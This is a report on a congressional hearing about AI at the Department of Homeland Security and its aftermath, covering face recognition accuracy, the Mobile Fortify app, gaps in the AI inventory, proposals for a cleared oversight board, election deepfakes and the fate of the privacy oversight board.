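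New attacks will keep appearing. iProov wrote that its staff watch for new attack tools and usually deploy a defense within 24 to 72 hours of an alert, but customers would still be exposed to a successful new attack until someone noticed it.

### What members asked about the border

Michael Guest asked how to vet migrants at the southwest border before officers released them. He said officials had recorded 3.2 million encounters there the previous year. Laperruque replied that photo quality makes a great difference. A close, well-lit picture taken during processing is much more likely to give an accurate result than one taken from a distance or at night.

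This answer was useful and fairly favorable to face recognition at a processing center, but it addressed only part of Guest's concern. A search can connect a migrant to a criminal record only if the database contains that person's photo. Someone with a conviction abroad that the United States does not know about will produce no match, however good the software is.

Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, asked about asylum claims. He thought smugglers or others might coach applicants to use certain keywords in their first interviews, and that a language barrier could hide the coaching. Michael Sikorski compared using AI in these interviews to the AI assistants his company builds for security analysts. He said an officer could compare the AI's reading of an interview with their own, "like Iron Man" putting on a suit. He added that he was definitely not an expert on the border.

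The analogy between cybersecurity and asylum screening is weak because a security analyst can often examine a suspicious file and find out whether the AI was right, while an asylum officer may never learn whether an applicant told the truth about events in another country. That makes it hard to train an AI system for asylum screening or measure its errors. Brecheen himself pointed out that applicants could use AI to prepare their answers.

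ICE began using an AI translation tool, developed with Microsoft Azure, in June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the tool is used in immigration interviews and that the public inventory did not list it as deployed until July 2026. The tool helps with the language barrier and does not judge whether anyone is lying, but a mistranslated answer could still damage an honest applicant's case.

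In answering members' questions, no witness gave measured results from a DHS screening system, and nobody followed up on Green's mention of X-ray bag scanning. iProov wrote that DHS regularly tested the resilience of the company's product, but gave no scores.

### Face recognition at DHS since the hearing

Laperruque told Green in writing that the department's public inventory of AI uses had disturbing gaps. The inventory listed face recognition at ICE only for Homeland Security Investigations, although reporters had found wider use in immigration enforcement. For CBP, it covered face recognition in entry and exit checks but left out its use by Border Patrol agents in the field.

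He also wondered whether ICE was using its phone-analysis AI on a CBP database of phone contents. CBP added data from up to 10,000 phones a year, kept it for 15 years and gave 2,700 staff access to it.

CBP and ICE began using a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025, a year after the hearing, according to FedScoop's report on the inventory that DHS released in January 2026. An officer in the field photographs a person's face or fingerprints with a phone, and the app compares the image with government records. The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

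In an email quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025), ICE told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. This is identification, often from the kind of uncontrolled photo that Laperruque had warned Guest about. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, however, describes the app's purpose as "confirming individuals' identities in the field", which sounds like verification.

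The app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search covered all of them and strangers' photos matched by mistake once in a million comparisons, it would return about 1,200 false matches. A real search may cover far fewer images, and DHS can set a stricter threshold for a match. But because false matches add up over many comparisons, a good score in one-to-one tests is weak evidence of how well this app performs.

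Bloomberg also reported that agents had pulled images while detaining American protesters. At the hearing, Laperruque had told Thompson that U.S. police had already used face recognition against peaceful protesters in a limited number of documented cases.

In a November 2025 letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition objected that ICE had made no privacy impact assessment specifically for the Mobile Fortify app. Such an assessment explains what personal data a system collects and how the agency protects it. An internal DHS review had found that the app required one, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing documents were enough.

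Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). MeriTalk counted 38 biometric uses in the inventory, 30 of them involving face recognition. CBP and ICE had about two-thirds of the biometric uses.

The inventory, as updated by DHS in July 2026, listed more than 50 "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output can be a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The White House budget office requires agencies to test such systems before deployment, monitor them for harm and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3 to comply or safely stop using a system. FedScoop found that DHS filled in most of the missing information about these safeguards months after the deadline.

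Some entries became less informative. CBP reclassified its mobile identity service for travelers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier text on managing the risks. DHS did explain a similar change for a tool that uses face recognition to detect visa fraud. It said officers used the tool as an advanced search function and did not base decisions mainly on its output.

ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated migrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. TSA launched a screening tool called Answer Engine on June 11, 2026. DHS reclassified the tool as high-impact and said the requirement for an appeal process did not apply to it. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at Laperruque's organization, disagreed, saying the tool could lead officials to stop someone from traveling or to detain them.

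## Recommendations to Congress and DHS, and what became of them

DHS decided for itself that Answer Engine did not need an appeal process. Laperruque had wanted Congress to limit that kind of discretion. He argued in his written testimony that internal rules are not enough, because the agency that has to follow them can also weaken them.

### An overseer with security clearances

Outside oversight usually begins when someone learns what an agency is doing, such as when a reporter finds a program, a researcher tests the software, or a defendant challenges the evidence in court. Secrecy makes this harder. Agencies have good reasons to hide active investigations and protect their sources, but Laperruque added that they classify more than they need to. Outsiders knew that police used face recognition, and researchers could test some of the products, but they often did not know what other national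 security AI existed to test.

He proposed a bipartisan board that would be independent but within the executive branch. Its members and staff would hold security clearances and have access to every use of AI for national security. The board would check that agencies followed the rules, press them to improve, publish what it could, and advise both Congress and the administration.

The model was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress established in a 2007 law to oversee counterterrorism programs. In 2014, the board reported that the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no meaningful counterterrorism value, despite its supporters' claims. Congress outlawed the program the next year. Laperruque's other example was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without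 individual warrants. The board's reports on Section 702 included more than a dozen recommendations and led to the declassification of hundreds of pieces of information.

Both examples suggest that an overseer with clearances can find out whether a secret program works. They are weaker evidence that such an overseer can expose a program or get the law changed. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the phone-records program in 2013, so public debate had begun before the board reported. On Section 702, the board's majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications. The House rejected a warrant requirement for such searches on a tie vote, and Congress renewed the law without one in April 2024.

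Laperruque did not want to leave all the work to a board. He also asked Congress for:

- **Declassification reviews.** Agencies would have to review their AI impact assessments, usage rules, legal analyses and effectiveness studies for release. If they blacked out so much that a document became hard to understand, they would add an unclassified summary.
- **Annual public reports.** Agencies would list the types of AI they used, the data it analyzed and its purposes. They would also report how many people it affected and how, and how many court proceedings involved evidence from AI.
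- **Limits on face recognition.** His organization's proposals covered warrants, a restriction to serious crimes, disclosure to people under arrest, accuracy standards, and limits on how far police could rely on a match.
- **Conditions on funding.** Agencies would need oversight arrangements in place before they received money for new national security uses of AI.

Readers could estimate how many people a system had wrongly flagged from its error rate and the number of people affected. But Congress would have to define "affected", because a face search could be counted as affecting only the person in the new photo, or everyone whose photo is in the database.

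Laperruque also wanted trained staff to review AI results and look for other evidence to support them. A person would have to approve any step that might affect someone's rights, such as choosing a target for surveillance. When Green asked whether measures such as "kill switches" could reassure the public, Laperruque again recommended human review. He stressed training because people tend to trust automated results.

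### Should security AI get lighter rules?

Sikorski asked policymakers to judge AI by its use, the data it processes and its effect on people. In the House Committee on Homeland Security record, he contrasted AI that helps decide who gets a loan or a college place, which he thought needed closer regulation, with AI that looks for malware. In reply to Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, he treated policing as high-risk too. He considered cyber defense different because it protects people and has to keep up with attackers who are also adopting AI.

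Higgins had asked where the company got its data. Sikorski said that it came from customers' firewalls, networks and computers and was very different from personal information. Higgins was not entirely satisfied, and pointed out that users agree to share data by clicking through terms that nobody reads.

The type of data a system processes is a poor guide to its risk. A login record can help an analyst catch a foreign hacker, but it can also lead an employer to investigate an employee. Sikorski himself told Ivey that his team responded to data theft by employees. A false alarm there could harm an innocent person even if the system processed only security data.

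Laperruque's answer to Clarke deals with this problem better. He said that every AI system should be subject to duties to make it accurate and effective, with stricter safeguards when AI helps decide whether someone becomes the target of an investigation, surveillance or arrest. Under that test, a malware scanner would face the basic duties, and a tool that picks out suspicious employees for investigators would also need the stricter safeguards.

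Laperruque and Sikorski agreed that rules should vary with risk, but disagreed mainly about the minimum requirements. Laperruque wanted independent testing even for low-risk systems, while Sikorski favored flexible guidance such as NIST's voluntary framework. Laperruque also wanted to ban some uses, including AI used to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime.

### What an overseer could keep secret

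Sikorski warned that requiring companies to publish how they train their AI and how it defends networks could give attackers "a road map". Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked how he would balance disclosure against that danger. He said it depended on the risk and that heavy oversight could slow innovation and protection, but he did not say what companies could safely publish.

Disclosing some details of a filter is dangerous, because an attacker who learns which signals it ignores can hide an attack among them. The filter's overall miss rate is much less useful to an attacker because it does not show which attacks get through. Sikorski had not given that rate for his own company's system.

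A board with clearances could meet much of his objection to public disclosure. Palo Alto Networks already shared threat data with DHS and the National Security Agency, and it had joined a CISA-led exercise on AI security incidents. The board could examine sensitive details in private and publish error rates and general findings. Laperruque's declassification reviews would also let agencies withhold passages.

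The board would oversee government use of AI, so it would still need contracts requiring vendors to hand over test data. Its files would attract foreign spies. Confidentiality would also do little to reduce the cost of compliance. Gecko wrote that keeping up with changing rules takes time and money from small companies, although it expected no compliance problems of its own.

The public could not read the documents and would have to trust the board's account of them, so the board's independence from the agencies it oversees is essential.

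### Test sites, start-up funding and training

Demmer wanted DHS to give companies places to test robots and sensors. Gecko had built its own, with sample boiler tubes and concrete missile silos. He objected to the Silicon Valley Innovation Program's staff limit and its cap of $1 million in federal contracts. He also asked DHS to open its small-business research grants to companies mostly owned by venture capital firms, as the Defense Department had done. Hardware costs more to develop than software, but each change would also have made it easier for Gecko to get federal money.

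Amlani asked for more investment in NIST, whose tests and standards let buyers compare products, and for a larger role for DHS's biometric test center in Maryland. He said that when the Defense Innovation Unit surveyed 25 leading engineering schools about where students wanted to work, NASA was the only government agency on the list.

Sikorski wanted children to learn about cybersecurity early and described a 15-month company program that trains recruits on the job. Garbarino said the country had more than half a million unfilled cyber jobs and suggested that employers hire for skills instead of degrees.

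### Election warnings

Several members worried about the November 2024 election. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, cited a January robocall in which a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote. He was particularly concerned about town and county clerks, who run elections with small budgets and little technical help.

Laperruque proposed that federal agencies warn local election offices about AI threats through the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which agencies already used to send cyberattack warnings to thousands of these offices. The new warnings could describe a new deepfake technique, fake polling information, or a flood of AI-written records requests meant to overwhelm an office. Agencies could also teach officials how such attacks work.

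Under the proposal, a clerk in one town could prepare for something that had already happened in another. Timothy Kennedy, a New York Democrat, asked whether CISA could also authenticate online content. Laperruque said that would be much harder for posts by ordinary people than for messages aimed at election officials.

Amlani suggested verifying who had created a video. Verification would help expose an impostor, but a verified person can still lie, and some people have good reasons to speak anonymously. Laperruque told Daniel Goldman that once people know about deepfakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

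After the election, researchers found less influence from AI than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the presidential result, but thought such material had amplified other false claims. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

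AI may have had effects that these findings missed, because researchers can rarely tell what changed a person's vote or persuaded someone to stay home. The findings are also a weak guide to later elections, since AI has become much more capable. They suggest that officials should look for all deception, whether or not AI produced it.

The network that Laperruque wanted to use did not last. In early 2025, CISA stopped funding the election information center and put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. The agency lost about a third of its workforce that year. At the hearing, Goldman had urged Republicans not to cut CISA's funding.

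Local officials then lost another source of federal support. In July 2026, Trump removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that career staff could continue the commission's daily work, but that the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards.

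### Bills and the town hall

Members brought four ideas of their own to the hearing or raised them there:

| Idea | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins's Transparent Automated Governance Act | Tell people when a federal agency uses AI to deal with them or make decisions about them, and let them appeal to a human | Did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| Carter's H.R. 8348 | Create a CISA task force on AI safety, security and accountability | Did not pass before that Congress ended |
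| Green's workforce bill | Train more people for cyber jobs | Introduced in September 2024 and again in February 2025; does not appear to have become law |
| Green's town hall | Let members question experts at length | Does not appear to have taken place under Green |

Green did not name the workforce bill at the hearing, but it was almost certainly the Cyber PIVOTT Act, which he introduced four months later. The bill offered scholarships for two-year cyber courses to students who agreed to work for the government afterwards. It fits Garbarino's preference for skills over degrees, but Green was already planning it, as he had told Sikorski that legislation was coming "pretty soon". Higgins and Carter had introduced their bills before the witnesses spoke, so the hearing did not prompt any of the three bills, though it gave the members a chance to promote them.

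Green left Congress in July 2025, and Garbarino succeeded him as chairman. In May 2026, committee members saw Anthropic's Mythos model at work in a demonstration. This was close to what Green had suggested, but nothing in the public record connects it to his idea.

### Federal AI policy after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The same month, DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board it had created under the order.

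Laperruque had put more emphasis on M-24-10, a March 2024 memo in which the White House budget office told agencies how to manage AI. He thought it should be the minimum standard for national security systems too. In April 2025, the office replaced it with M-25-21, which kept the main safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing and appeals, but left out separate duties to look for discrimination and to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Thompson, a Democrat, had put bias first among his principles, and a bill by Higgins, a Republican, would have required notice.

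The public inventory of AI uses survived. It began under Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in 2020, so it did not depend on Biden's order. Neither budget office memo covers national security systems, where Laperruque thought the need for oversight was greatest.

The change of president explains these decisions better than anything said at the hearing. Even the appeals to a human reviewer that Higgins wanted were already in the 2024 memo. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have created the AI board that Laperruque recommended or adopted his limits on face recognition.

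### What happened to the existing board

In January 2025, Trump fired the Democratic members of the board that Laperruque wanted to copy. That left one Republican on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued. A third fired member, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

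The law did not explicitly say whether a president could fire board members at will. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump could not, because members would then be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The White House argued that the Constitution lets a president remove people who exercise executive authority.

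The administration appealed, and the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's ruling on July 1 (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In October, the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about firing members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

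Court rulings then further strengthened the president's power to dismiss board members. In December 2025, the appeals court struck down protections against dismissal without cause at two other boards (Proskauer, *Removable at Will*). The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* ended such protections for independent agencies, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). The privacy board's case still seemed to be open in November 2026, when James published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. A victory could now restore only LeBlanc, because Felten's time on the board would have ended in January 2026.

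An AI board built on the same model could lose its members just as quickly, and courts might strike down a clause forbidding dismissal without cause. Congress could instead give the work to the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, which does not answer to the president, but it would still have to make sure the office could see classified systems. Declassification reviews and annual reports would not need a board, but Congress would have to enforce them if an agency published late or left things out.
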